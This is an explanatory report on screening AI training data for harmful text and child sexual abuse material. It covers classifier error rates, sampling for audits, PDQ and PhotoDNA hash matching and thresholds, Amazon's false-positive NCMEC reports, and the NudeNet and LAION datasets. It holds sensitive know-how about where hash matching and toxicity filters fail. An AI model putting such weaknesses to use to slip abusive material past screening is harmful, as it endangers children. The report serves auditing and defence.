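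Filters that block web addresses don't mistake innocent words for harmful ones, but they can't block a site that nobody has listed yet. They also miss spam that surrounds a clean article. The page full of gambling spam that Zhang and colleagues found in mC4 belongs to a news site, which an adult blocklist would have no reason to include.

### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier learns from labelled examples to score how toxic a text is. The developer chooses a cut-off and removes everything that scores above it. Many classifiers learned from short comments, but web pages are much longer. One solution is to split each page into pieces, score each piece and use the highest score for the page. This finds toxic text anywhere on the page, but it also causes more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of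 harmless pages that have 20 pieces.

Averaging the scores reduces this problem, but a long clean article can then outweigh the spam around it. Some classifiers process text only up to a fixed length. HarmFormer, a filter from Microsoft, processes only the first 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, so it would miss spam at the end of a long page.

News reports are hard to classify because an article that quotes a racist speech contains the same words as the speech, and the classifier has to distinguish reporting the view from promoting it. Medical text causes similar errors. The toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus flagged a sentence about how doctors scrape warts to examine them.

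Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google, is one of the most widely used classifiers. Developers have used it both to clean corpora and to measure how toxic they are. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stop after December 31, 2026, with no help for users moving to a replacement. A developer who filtered a corpus with it will then be unable to rerun the filter to check whether it missed a particular page.

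### Quality classifiers

Developers also use classifiers that keep text resembling a trusted source, such as Wikipedia. Some expect these classifiers to also remove harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested this by counting how many sentences flagged by word lists and toxicity classifiers passed two quality filters.

The filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of the flagged ones. (The 90.5% is from the paper's table; its text gives 93.5%.) The other filter, modelled on a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, called OpenWebText, kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both filters were therefore more likely to keep a flagged sentence than an average one, and the second would raise the flagged share of the corpus by about a quarter.

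Some of these flagged sentences were harmless, since one of the lists flagged any sentence containing "married to". The result still shows that quality filters are a poor substitute for a safety filter, though it doesn't prove that they favour abuse.

The developers of Apertus relied on this kind of substitute. According to their technical report, *Apertus* (2025), they didn't apply their toxicity filter to FineWeb-Edu, a large English corpus, because another classifier had already selected its pages for educational content. FineWeb-Edu makes up 56% of the text that Altemir Mariñas and colleagues indexed.

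### Language models as judges

A large language model can classify pages using written rules about what counts as harmful. It handles context better than a word list, but running it over billions of pages is expensive, and the results depend heavily on which model is used.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) presents TTP, a set of rules written for OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify toxic web pages. GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages in a set of 491 expert-labelled web pages. With the same rules, Google's Gemini 2 Flash found 55%, the smaller Gemma 2 27B found 23%, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. Mendu and colleagues expected the drop because they had tuned the wording to GPT-4o. A developer who switches to a cheaper model would have to test the filter again.

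### Languages without a classifier

Apertus's developers trained it on text in 1,811 languages but had toxicity classifiers for only nine. In each of the nine, they removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores, regardless of how many were toxic. If 1% of the documents in a language are toxic, at least four-fifths of what this rule removes is not toxic. If 10% are toxic, at least half of the toxic documents remain. For languages outside the 20 largest, the developers used the text from FineWeb2 unchanged.

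Training a classifier for the other languages requires labelled examples, and the available data may be unsuitable. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audits resources for Hausa, Swahili and French. One dataset that researchers reuse for safety work was built to study positive and negative sentiment, and its creators deleted offensive content while collecting it, so a toxicity classifier would have little to learn from what remained.

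Chinese has plenty of tools and data, but results vary widely between corpora. In their 2026 audit, Zhang and colleagues built tokenisers from samples of 11 open Chinese corpora and labelled the tokens with the same kind of detector they had used in their earlier study. Polluted tokens made up 83.38% of long Chinese tokens in OSCAR, 25.41% in mC4 and 0.50% in WuDao, a corpus from a research institute in Beijing. In the Chinese part of Common Crawl, the share rose from 34.83% in 2024 to 79.52% in 2026.

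These figures cover only tokens with three or more Chinese characters, weighted by how often each one occurs, so they are not shares of documents. Spam is especially common among long tokens, which helps explain why the figure for mC4 is so much higher than the group's earlier estimate of 2% to 3% of all the Chinese text.

Cleaning reduced some categories more than others. ChineseWebText, another of the 11 corpora, gives every page a quality score and offers a subset containing only the best pages. The polluted share was 2.35% in the full corpus and 0.50% in the subset. Gambling fell from 0.22% to 0.02%, but adult content stayed at 0.05%.

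The ranking of the cleanest corpora, which range from 0.50% to 0.75%, is unreliable because the labelling model got 2.68% of tokens wrong in a test, several times the difference between these corpora. Most of what it flagged in them was odd phrases such as "one's own little", rather than pornography or gambling.

### Filters that flag different text

Developers often report that they filtered for harmful content but don't explain how. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the filtering methods into eight types, from choosing trusted sources to blocking web addresses. (The two rounds of collection they describe found 47 and 13 reports, which add up to 60.) For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of a filter for harmful text. The companies may have used one, but an outsider can't tell from the reports.

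Different filters remove different text. Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 English documents from the August 2024 crawl and selected the parts that mention a known person. They then ran seven filters: two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and the two quality classifiers.

Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, a program called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, so their results mostly overlap on the worst cases. But it flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Profanity-check and Dolma's classifier both flagged only about a quarter of the sentences that at least one of them flagged.

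Some of the disagreement comes from the cut-offs. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted a sentence as toxic according to Perspective only if it scored at least 0.8. Mendu and colleagues found that a cut-off of 0.4 worked best for their pages. A report that a developer used Perspective is therefore incomplete without the cut-off.

The filters also removed some people's names more often than others'. The table gives the percentage of mentions removed. The researchers use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities in the West, such as African Americans.

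| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Hatebase list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perspective API | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Quality, Wikipedia | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| Quality, OpenWebText | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

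Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers always remove women's names at a higher rate than men's. The table mostly supports this, but the Hatebase list removed post-colonial men slightly more often than Western women, and Perspective removed post-colonial women at the same rate as men. The quality filters removed men more often.

Part of the gap reflects what the pages are about. Among the Western women whose names the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common for Western women in the full sample. Filtering out pornography also removes these women's names, which a developer may reasonably accept. But actors and singers also rank high on the lists of removed names, and their pages may be harmless.

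A second audit looked for harmful text that filters had missed. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guardrails over 257,210 Common Crawl sentences that none of four pretraining filters had flagged. A guardrail is a model that checks a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Each of the three flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of the sentences, or 1.5% to 4.2%.

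Many of these flags concerned harms that the filters were not meant to find. Of the flags from Meta's Llama Guard, 69% were about privacy or intellectual property. But another guardrail, MD-Judge, put 2,948 sentences in the category of toxicity and harmful stereotypes, which three of the four filters target. All three guardrails flagged an advertisement for sex webcams that had passed all four filters.

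Text that a guardrail flags isn't necessarily harmful either. Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to read 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters had flagged. The researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the remaining 11.5% isn't an estimate of the filters' precision on ordinary web text.

They also report that the Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Both rates would be much lower across the whole crawl, because the sample includes only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged.

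### Three million pages of English web text

The best estimates of how much harmful text gets into English corpora come from Mendu and colleagues, who separated pages that promote harm ("toxic") from pages that only discuss it ("topical"). For example, a guide to buying drugs online would be toxic, while an article about drug policy would be topical. They used GPT-4o with the TTP rules to label a million pages each from Common Crawl and two filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb.

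| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, any harm | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Ideological harm, such as misinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Topical, any harm | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The percentages for individual harms add up to more than the totals because a page can contain several harms. Mendu and colleagues write that explicit pornography makes up 78% of all toxic content in Common Crawl, but in the table, all sexual content accounts for only 2.2 of the 4.1 percentage points, or 54%. They may have meant 78% of the sexual content.

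FineWeb is almost as toxic as the raw crawl, but it has less than half as much sexual content and a larger share of nearly every other kind of toxic content. Its filters removed a lot of pornography, along with shopping pages and other poor text, so articles, including ones that promote extreme diets or false cures, make up more of what is left. Someone who checked FineWeb only for pornography would think it much cleaner than it is.

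Mendu and colleagues then used the labels to train HarmFormer, a small model that needs little enough compute to run on a whole corpus. The next table compares TTP and HarmFormer. TTP's scores come from the 491 pages labelled by experts, and HarmFormer's come from a separate set of pages labelled by TTP.

| Harm | TTP precision | TTP recall | HarmFormer precision | HarmFormer recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
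| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Ideological | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sexual | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Self-inflicted | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Any toxic | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the expert-labelled pages, Perspective API had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51, so it missed about half of the toxic pages, even though the researchers split each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score. It missed them partly because it wasn't built to detect things like misinformation or advice on self-harm.

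HarmFormer has an overall recall of 0.81, but its recall varies widely by type of harm. It finds 88% of sexual pages but only 44% of hateful and violent ones. Most of its false alarms were news reports, and TTP had trouble with the same pages.

HarmFormer's scores show how well it reproduces TTP's labels, not how well it detects harm. It scored 0.88 on both measures for self-inflicted harm, but TTP's precision for this category was only 0.59. The experts had found only 12 such pages, and TTP's scores are consistent with finding ten of them and wrongly flagging seven others. HarmFormer may have learned to repeat that kind of mistake, so FineWeb's 1.6% figure for self-inflicted harm is doubtful.

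In a test on short texts that people had labelled for OpenAI, HarmFormer's recall was 0.84 but its precision fell to 0.64.

### What remains in a billion documents

Suppose a developer runs HarmFormer on a billion English documents from Common Crawl, of which 41 million (4.1%) are toxic. With a recall of 0.81, the filter catches 33.2 million and leaves 7.8 million in the corpus.

Overall recall also depends on the mixture of harms. If 0.2% of the documents, or 2 million, promote hate or violence, a filter with a recall of 0.44 misses 1.1 million of them.

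The true number remaining could be higher because TTP found only 79% of the toxic pages. If HarmFormer misses every toxic page that TTP misses, its real recall is 0.79 × 0.81, or 0.64, and 14.8 million toxic documents remain. It might catch some of those pages, so 0.64 is a cautious estimate.

Even a good filter therefore leaves millions of harmful documents in a corpus of this size. An investigator who finds one can infer almost nothing from it about whether the developer was careless.

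### Why precision changes on a raw crawl

A filter's precision depends on the base rate, the share of harmful items in the whole corpus. Test sets usually contain far more harmful pages than the web does, so HarmFormer's precision would probably be lower on the crawl than the 0.88 it scored in testing, and it would remove more than the 4.5 million harmless documents that 0.88 implies.

In a balanced test set with 100 toxic pages and 100 others, a recall of 0.81 means that the filter flags 81 of the toxic pages. A precision of 0.88 means that it also flags 11 of the others, so its false-positive rate is 11%. If the filter wrongly flags 11% of the crawl's 959 million non-toxic documents, it removes about 105 million of them along with 33.2 million toxic ones, and its precision falls to 24%.

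In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

where $b$ is the base rate, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate. Here is how precision changes when $r$ stays at 0.81 and $f$ at 0.11:

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 4.1% | 24% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.2% | 1.5% |

HarmFormer's test set wasn't balanced in exactly this way. Mendu and colleagues left out most of the safe pages but don't report the final mixture. About 101,000 of their three million pages were toxic, and they selected 258,000 pages in all, so at most 39% of the selection was toxic. (The training and test set sizes they list add up to 281,000, which would lower the maximum to 36%.) At either maximum, the same calculation gives a precision of about a third on the crawl.

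The real figure could be better, because the harmless pages in a test set are often unusually difficult. This one contained a large share of topical pages, which HarmFormer is most likely to flag by mistake. Most harmless pages in the crawl are ordinary ones such as shops and company websites, which probably have a much lower false-positive rate. TTP flagged only 4.1% of Common Crawl, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 4% of the harmless pages there.

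Neither 88% nor 24% is a safe prediction of a filter's precision on a particular crawl. The only way to know the precision is to have people read a random sample of the pages the filter flagged in that crawl.

### How many documents to read

Measuring recall is harder because the missed documents are among those the filter didn't flag. The developer needs one random sample from the flagged documents and another from the rest. Suppose a filter flags 50 million of a billion documents. People read 1,000 of the flagged ones and find that 660 are harmful, which suggests 33 million harmful documents among those flagged. They also read 5,000 of the remaining 950 million and find 41 harmful ones, which suggests 7.8 million more. The estimated recall is 33 / (33 + 7.8), or 81%.

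This estimate is fairly rough because it depends on only 41 documents. Another sample of the same size might easily contain 30 or 55, so the recall could be anywhere from about 76% to 86%.

For rare harms, even a large sample may contain no examples. That result still limits how common the harm can be. If a share $p$ of the documents is harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

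$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A developer who reads 3,000 documents and finds nothing can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below about one in 1,000.

| Share to rule out | Documents to read | Could still remain in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1,000 |

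At a minute per document, checking the documents takes 50 hours for the second row, 500 for the third and about 50,000 for the last. People can't do the last check without help from a model. But if the model finds only 61% of hateful pages, as TTP did in the expert test, the developer needs about 1.6 times as many documents for the same guarantee.

The sample also has to represent the data the model trains on. Some developers repeat their best pages, as Olmo 3's did, and Altemir Mariñas and colleagues found that about 68% of the documents in one part of the Apertus data were copies. If the developer samples before adding such copies, the sample won't reflect how often each page appears in training.

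Some auditors, including Zhang and colleagues in their 2026 audit, save time by reading one continuous stretch of a corpus. In one test on Common Crawl, this was as accurate as random sampling and 22 times faster, but it could go badly wrong if a corpus is sorted by website or date. Zhang and colleagues needed only 0.25% of the text to estimate the main categories of pollution with a relative error of about 4%. Such a small sample is enough because their method counts common phrases, but it wouldn't find a harm that appears on a few hundred pages.

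For very rare material, searching is better than sampling. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched for 17 chemicals from a book on chemical weapons. Most hits were for everyday substances such as glycerine, but many were for bromopicrin and methyldichloroarsine, which have few innocent uses. A substantial number of these were in languages other than English. Someone still has to read the hits, and a search finds only the words that the searcher thought of. Hash matching allows a similar lookup for known illegal images.

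### When to call an entry inadvertent

A developer can say that harmful text slipped through a filter only if a filter was designed to catch that kind of harm. The investigator should therefore check whether one was. A list of sexual terms can't catch a private address or a bomb recipe, and a quality classifier isn't designed to detect harm. If there was no suitable filter, the developer may still have been unaware of the material, but making the existing filters more accurate wouldn't have helped.

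The filter also has to work in the document's language. Apertus had a toxicity classifier for German but not for Kabyle, a Berber language spoken in Algeria. If the same insult got into the training data in both languages, the German page would be a filter error, while the Kabyle page would never have been filtered for toxicity. The developers disclosed this gap, so they knew about it, though not necessarily about the insult. If nobody had reported abuse in the Kabyle text, it is fair to call the insult's inclusion inadvertent, but the fault lies in the decision not to check.

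Finally, the investigator should ask whether anyone sampled the filter's output, how many documents they read and what they found. If people read 3,000 documents from the filtered corpus and found no instructions for making weapons, the check could still have been reasonable even if one such page turns up later. Without a sample, the developer had no basis for believing that the filter worked on that corpus, even if it scored well on a test set.

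This last test exposes a weakness in Miyashita's scheme, which would reward developers for not checking what their filters miss. If a developer samples the output and learns that, say, 0.8% of the corpus is still toxic, then under a strict reading all the remaining toxic material belongs to the known route. A developer who never samples can still claim not to have noticed it.

The narrower meaning of "known" proposed earlier, knowledge of a kind of material in a named source, mostly avoids this. A developer who only has an estimate that 7.8 million toxic documents are scattered through a billion doesn't know which ones to remove, so those documents can still count as inadvertent. If the sample shows that most of them are escort advertisements in the Korean part of one corpus, the developer can act on that finding, and leaving them in from then on is a choice.

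## Screening image data for child sexual abuse material

Developers mainly find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) through hash matching, which compares each file with a list of images that child protection organisations have already identified. The main US list comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that also receives reports of suspected abuse through its CyberTipline and makes them available to the police. Hash matching works because offenders share the same pictures for years. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* mentions one child whose images have appeared more than 1.4 million times in files sent to it.

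### Exact and perceptual fingerprints

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Developers can use a list of hashes to search for illegal images without needing copies of those images.

An exact hash, also called a cryptographic hash, changes completely if a single pixel changes. A match therefore means that two files are almost certainly identical, but a resized copy will not match the original. This is a serious weakness because, as *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) points out, abuse images often change slightly as people share them.

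A perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks, so similar pictures get similar hashes. One example is PDQ, which Facebook released as open-source software. Documentation on pkg.go.dev, a catalogue of program code, lists its steps:

1. Shrink the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
2. Convert it to shades of grey.
3. Smooth it and shrink it again, to 64 by 64.
4. Describe the result as a sum of wave patterns, and keep a block of 16 by 16 numbers for the coarsest patterns.
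5. Replace each number with a 1 if it is above the median and a 0 if it isn't.

The result is a string of 256 ones and zeros that leaves out most of the colour and fine detail that a photo filter or resizing would change. PhotoDNA, Microsoft's older and more widely used program, also starts by converting the image to grey and shrinking it, according to *Do You See What I See?* (2022). Microsoft has never published the full method.

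### The match threshold

To compare two PDQ hashes, a program counts the positions where they differ. The hashes of identical pictures differ in none, and those of unrelated pictures differ in about 128, because half of each hash is ones and half is zeros. The developer sets a threshold, and two hashes match if the number of differences is at or below it. PDQ's specification recommends 31. A higher threshold catches copies with heavier edits, but also more unrelated pictures that look alike as blurry grey patterns.

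Such coincidences are more common than theory suggests. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, tested NeuralHash, which Apple designed to find abuse images among customers' photos. If the bits in its 96-bit hashes were random, it would take about 280 trillion images to find two different ones with the same hash. The researchers found several such pairs among about 65,000 photographs of faces, presumably because portraits have similar layouts. With PhotoDNA, they found different images with very close hashes after 25,000 to 131,000 images, depending on the threshold.

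The European Commission has repeated an estimate that PhotoDNA produces at most one false positive in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure to a 2019 report in which one of PhotoDNA's creators gave it without explaining how he arrived at it. If the rate applies to each comparison between two hashes, checking a billion images against a list of 12 million would produce about 240,000 false matches.

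### Images that are not on the list

NCMEC adds a hash to its list only after analysts have reviewed the image or video at least three times. By the end of 2025, it was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. A photograph that nobody has reported isn't on the list. British border officers use a scanner with the same limit. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the scanner would not detect abuse images on a phone if none of them were in the police database.

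Generative AI makes this problem worse. As the National Association of Attorneys General explained in August 2026, offenders once mostly shared copies of existing files but can now create new ones. Loosening the threshold doesn't help, because a new picture isn't an altered copy of a listed one, so a classifier or a person has to find it.

### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of images and videos from the public web that it had collected to train AI models. It flagged 1,098,047 of them as possible CSAM, removed them before training and reported them all to NCMEC.

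The press misread these reports twice. In July 2025 a *New York Times* headline said that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet. The article cited NCMEC's count of 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that a correction the next day still didn't mention training data.

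Bloomberg corrected the record in a January 2026 story, reprinted by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon told Bloomberg that none of the reports concerned AI-generated images. The company had matched web data against hashes of known abuse images. The story could lead readers to conclude that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of photographs of real victims, but it also quoted a spokesperson who said that the company used "an over-inclusive threshold" with "a high percentage of false positives".

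Amazon then had people review the flagged items. According to Amazon's transparency report for 2025, 4,376 were CSAM and the other 1,093,671, or 99.60%, were false positives. The company withdrew the reports on the false positives.

The precision of the scan was therefore

$$\frac{4{,}376}{1{,}098{,}047} \approx 0.4\%$$

or about one real item in every 251 flagged. Yet the scan wrongly flagged only a tiny share of what it checked. If "billions" means at least two billion, that share was under 0.06%. The precision was so poor because of the low base rate: confirmed items made up at most about two in a million.

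The 99.60% figure doesn't measure recall. The scan found nearly all the abuse images if the data contained 4,500 of them, but only about 11% if it contained 40,000. Sampling the unflagged files would show which total is closer, but reviewers might look through a million files and find only a couple of abuse images. A loose threshold probably helped the scan catch altered copies of listed images, but it couldn't help the scan find images missing from the list.

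Amazon's threshold was reasonable for removing files, because losing a million harmless pictures out of billions does little damage to a training set, while keeping an abuse image could do a great deal. It was a poor threshold for reporting, because NCMEC has to process every report it receives. Amazon could have removed everything the scan flagged and reported only what human reviewers confirmed. It already had reviewers check matches at Amazon Photos, its storage service for customers.

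### Reports without a source

NCMEC's main complaint was that it couldn't act on the reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon had provided almost nothing about where the material came from or whether it was still online. With a web address, NCMEC can ask the host to remove an image, and removal took 2.6 days on average in 2025. Amazon is one of NCMEC's funders and has a seat on its board.

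Amazon's spokesperson replied that "because of how this data is sourced", the company lacked the details needed for an actionable report. NCMEC, however, later told the US Senate that an Amazon representative had said the company's systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user associated with it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, quoting NCMEC, noted that the law does not specify what a report must contain.

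In an April letter to Grassley, Amazon (2026) wrote that it had since given NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed items "where available". Amazon could therefore recover at least some of the missing information, but it didn't explain in the letter why it hadn't supplied it earlier. Some of the images may have stayed online for months during the delay.

In 2026, Amazon also added screening filters that it says "substantially reduce" false positives, and it promised to include source details in future reports where it has them. NCMEC confirms that Amazon's reports improved significantly early that year. Amazon hasn't disclosed the new false-positive rate, or the old or new threshold, in either the letter or the transparency report.

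### What NCMEC's form left out

Part of the confusion came from NCMEC's own reporting form, which had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed NCMEC staff and technology companies, explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies ticked it for very different things, including AI-generated images, text prompts asking for them, and old photographs found in training data. At least 78% of the reports with the box ticked in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated material. A press release for a Senate bill nevertheless cited the *Times* story as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading.

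NCMEC answered that it was modernising the form but that companies decide what to put in it. NCMEC also said Amazon's reports had included neither the file nor its hash, and that it had learned of the false positives only the week before. Pfefferkorn blamed both organisations, saying that Amazon could have explained the reports in a few sentences at the start and that NCMEC should have asked why one company was suddenly sending 25 times as many reports as before.

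The 99.60% figure is Amazon's own finding. NCMEC couldn't have used Amazon's reports to check the later review because the reports left out the files and hashes.

In March 2026, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gave a breakdown of the AI-related reports from 2025:

| Subject of the report | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| CSAM in other companies' training data | over 12,000 |
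| Users altering abuse files with AI, without text prompts | over 145,000 |
| Users uploading files with text prompts to try to generate CSAM | over 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as grooming by chat | over 3,000 |
| Unclear how AI was involved | over 133,000 |

The second row is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's story, which said the other companies had together made only "a handful of reports" from their training data. Amazon's 4,376 confirmed items are only about a third of the 12,000 reports from other companies, so it no longer looks like the extreme outlier it did in January. The other companies' reports may also include false positives, since NCMEC doesn't say how many it confirmed.

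NCMEC doesn't name the companies behind the 12,000 reports. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had found and reported possible CSAM in training data. Meta said it scans its data but wouldn't say whether it had found any. Anthropic said it also scans its data and had made no such reports.

### Testing without the images

Nobody can legally publish a collection of abuse images for testing filters. US federal law bans knowingly possessing such images for any purpose, and the National Association of Attorneys General confirms that this includes research. Some states, such as Arkansas, allow certain safety tests under their own laws, but Tech Policy Press notes that this doesn't protect anyone from federal law. Britain's new act lets the government authorise organisations to hold AI models built to generate abuse images in order to test them. The act's factsheet doesn't mention permission to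 hold image collections for testing filters.

*Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues) confirms that no standard test set exists for classifiers that detect new abuse images. Researchers therefore can't compare these classifiers on a shared public benchmark, as they can with toxicity classifiers. The paper also notes that viewing the material can traumatise reviewers, which limits how much human checking even an authorised organisation can do.

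Hash matching is easier to test lawfully because the program doesn't need to recognise abuse. A developer can hash ordinary photographs, then crop, compress and resize them, and count how many altered copies still match. Comparing unrelated photographs gives an estimate of false matches. But Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's result with faces suggests that a test on landscapes could make a program look far more accurate than it would be on pictures of people. These tests also don't show how many abuse images are missing from the hash list.

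### The NudeNet dataset

In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, found abuse images in NudeNet, a dataset that developers use to train nudity detectors. The centre's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. Using hash matching and manual review, the centre found nearly 680 images, about one in 1,000, that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material involving minors. More than 120 of these showed identified or known victims. The true share of harmful images may be higher because the centre searched only for material it already knew.

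The dataset had been available for download since June 2019. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier, so many people relied on the dataset without opening it. The hosting site removed the images after the centre notified it. Stanford researchers had found similar material in 2023 in LAION-5B, a much larger image dataset.

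Finding child sexual abuse material in a dataset can be risky. According to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, an app developer named Mark Russo uploaded the NudeNet dataset to Google Drive without knowing what it contained, and Google suspended his accounts. Russo reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which led to its removal, but he remained locked out for months. Anyone screening an unfamiliar image dataset should scan it before copying it to a cloud service, and should not open or forward flagged files to check them.

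### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor should first ask whether the developer recorded where each file came from. The record should include at least the web address, the date of download and the name of any dataset that supplied the file. It has to stay with the file through every later step, because a developer who discards it may be unable to tell NCMEC where an abuse image is.

The auditor should also ask who reviewed the matches before the developer reported them. A random sample of 300 of Amazon's flagged files would probably have contained only one or two real abuse images, which would have shown that the threshold was unsuitable for automatic reports. Trained staff with legal advice have to do this review. Once they recognise an abuse image, a reporting duty may apply, so they shouldn't wait to finish the sample before reporting it.

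A claim that a developer "scanned for CSAM" means little unless the developer also gives the hashing program, the hash list and its date, and the match threshold. Grouping the results by distance from the listed hashes makes the report more useful. For example, if nearly all the confirmed images differ from a listed hash in fewer than ten positions, the developer can report close matches quickly and review more distant ones before reporting them.

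The date when an image's hash was added to a list also helps to establish the route. If the hash was already on a list that the developer could use when collecting the data, a routine scan would probably have found the image, and a developer who never ran one can't blame the limits of the technology. A small research group may not have had access to a list, because NCMEC shares its own with technology companies. If the hash was not yet on any list, even a careful developer could have missed the image, and its inclusion was most likely inadvertent.

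## When developers knew and left the material in

To classify material under the known route, an investigator has to show that the developer had learned of that kind of material in a particular source and still had time to remove it. If an image's hash was already on a list, the developer could have found the image, but the listing doesn't show that anyone did.

### What counts as evidence of knowledge

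Published warnings are easy to find and usually have a date, but the developer may not have read them. A warning is much stronger evidence that the developer knew if the developer cited or replied to it, or if somebody posted it where the developer's staff handle complaints.

A developer's own documentation can show that the developer knew about harmful material in the data. General disclaimers prove little, because almost everyone who publishes web data warns that some of it may offend. The evidence is stronger when the developer names the kind of material and explains the decision to keep it.

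Internal labels are more specific still. A developer that has run a classifier over its data and stored the scores has a list of the files that are probably harmful and can easily delete them. The scores are automated estimates, so they don't prove that a person looked at a given file.

If a model comes out a year after a report of harmful material, that is fairly strong evidence that the developer had a chance to act. A release three weeks after the report is almost no evidence, because developers usually settle the data and the vocabulary months before a model comes out.

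### LAION's image sets

The public record on LAION-5B includes all of this evidence. LAION is a nonprofit that publishes open datasets for training image models. Each entry in LAION-5B is a link to an image on the web, with the caption that the site's owner wrote for people who can't see it. LAION took the links from Common Crawl, downloaded the images, and discarded those that didn't match their captions, using CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image fits a text. It then published the links without the images.

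Most of the dates below come from LAION's posts. The user reports come from 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) and Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | LAION releases LAION-400M, with pornography tagged and left in |
| 2021 | LAION's lead engineer writes in a public chat that there is "no guarantee" that all illegal links are out |
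| October 2021 | Outside researchers report pornography and images of rape in LAION-400M |
| March 2022 | LAION releases LAION-5B, with an "unsafe" score for each image |
| August 2022 | A user reports an entry whose caption relates to paedophilia |
| March 2023 | A LAION engineer replies that the link is dead and that the entry is gone |
| April 2023 | Developers start flagging some of the illegal images in online forums |
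| September 2023 | David Thiel of Stanford begins an audit |
| December 19, 2023 | LAION withdraws its datasets |
| December 20, 2023 | Thiel publishes the audit |
| August 30, 2024 | LAION releases a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B |

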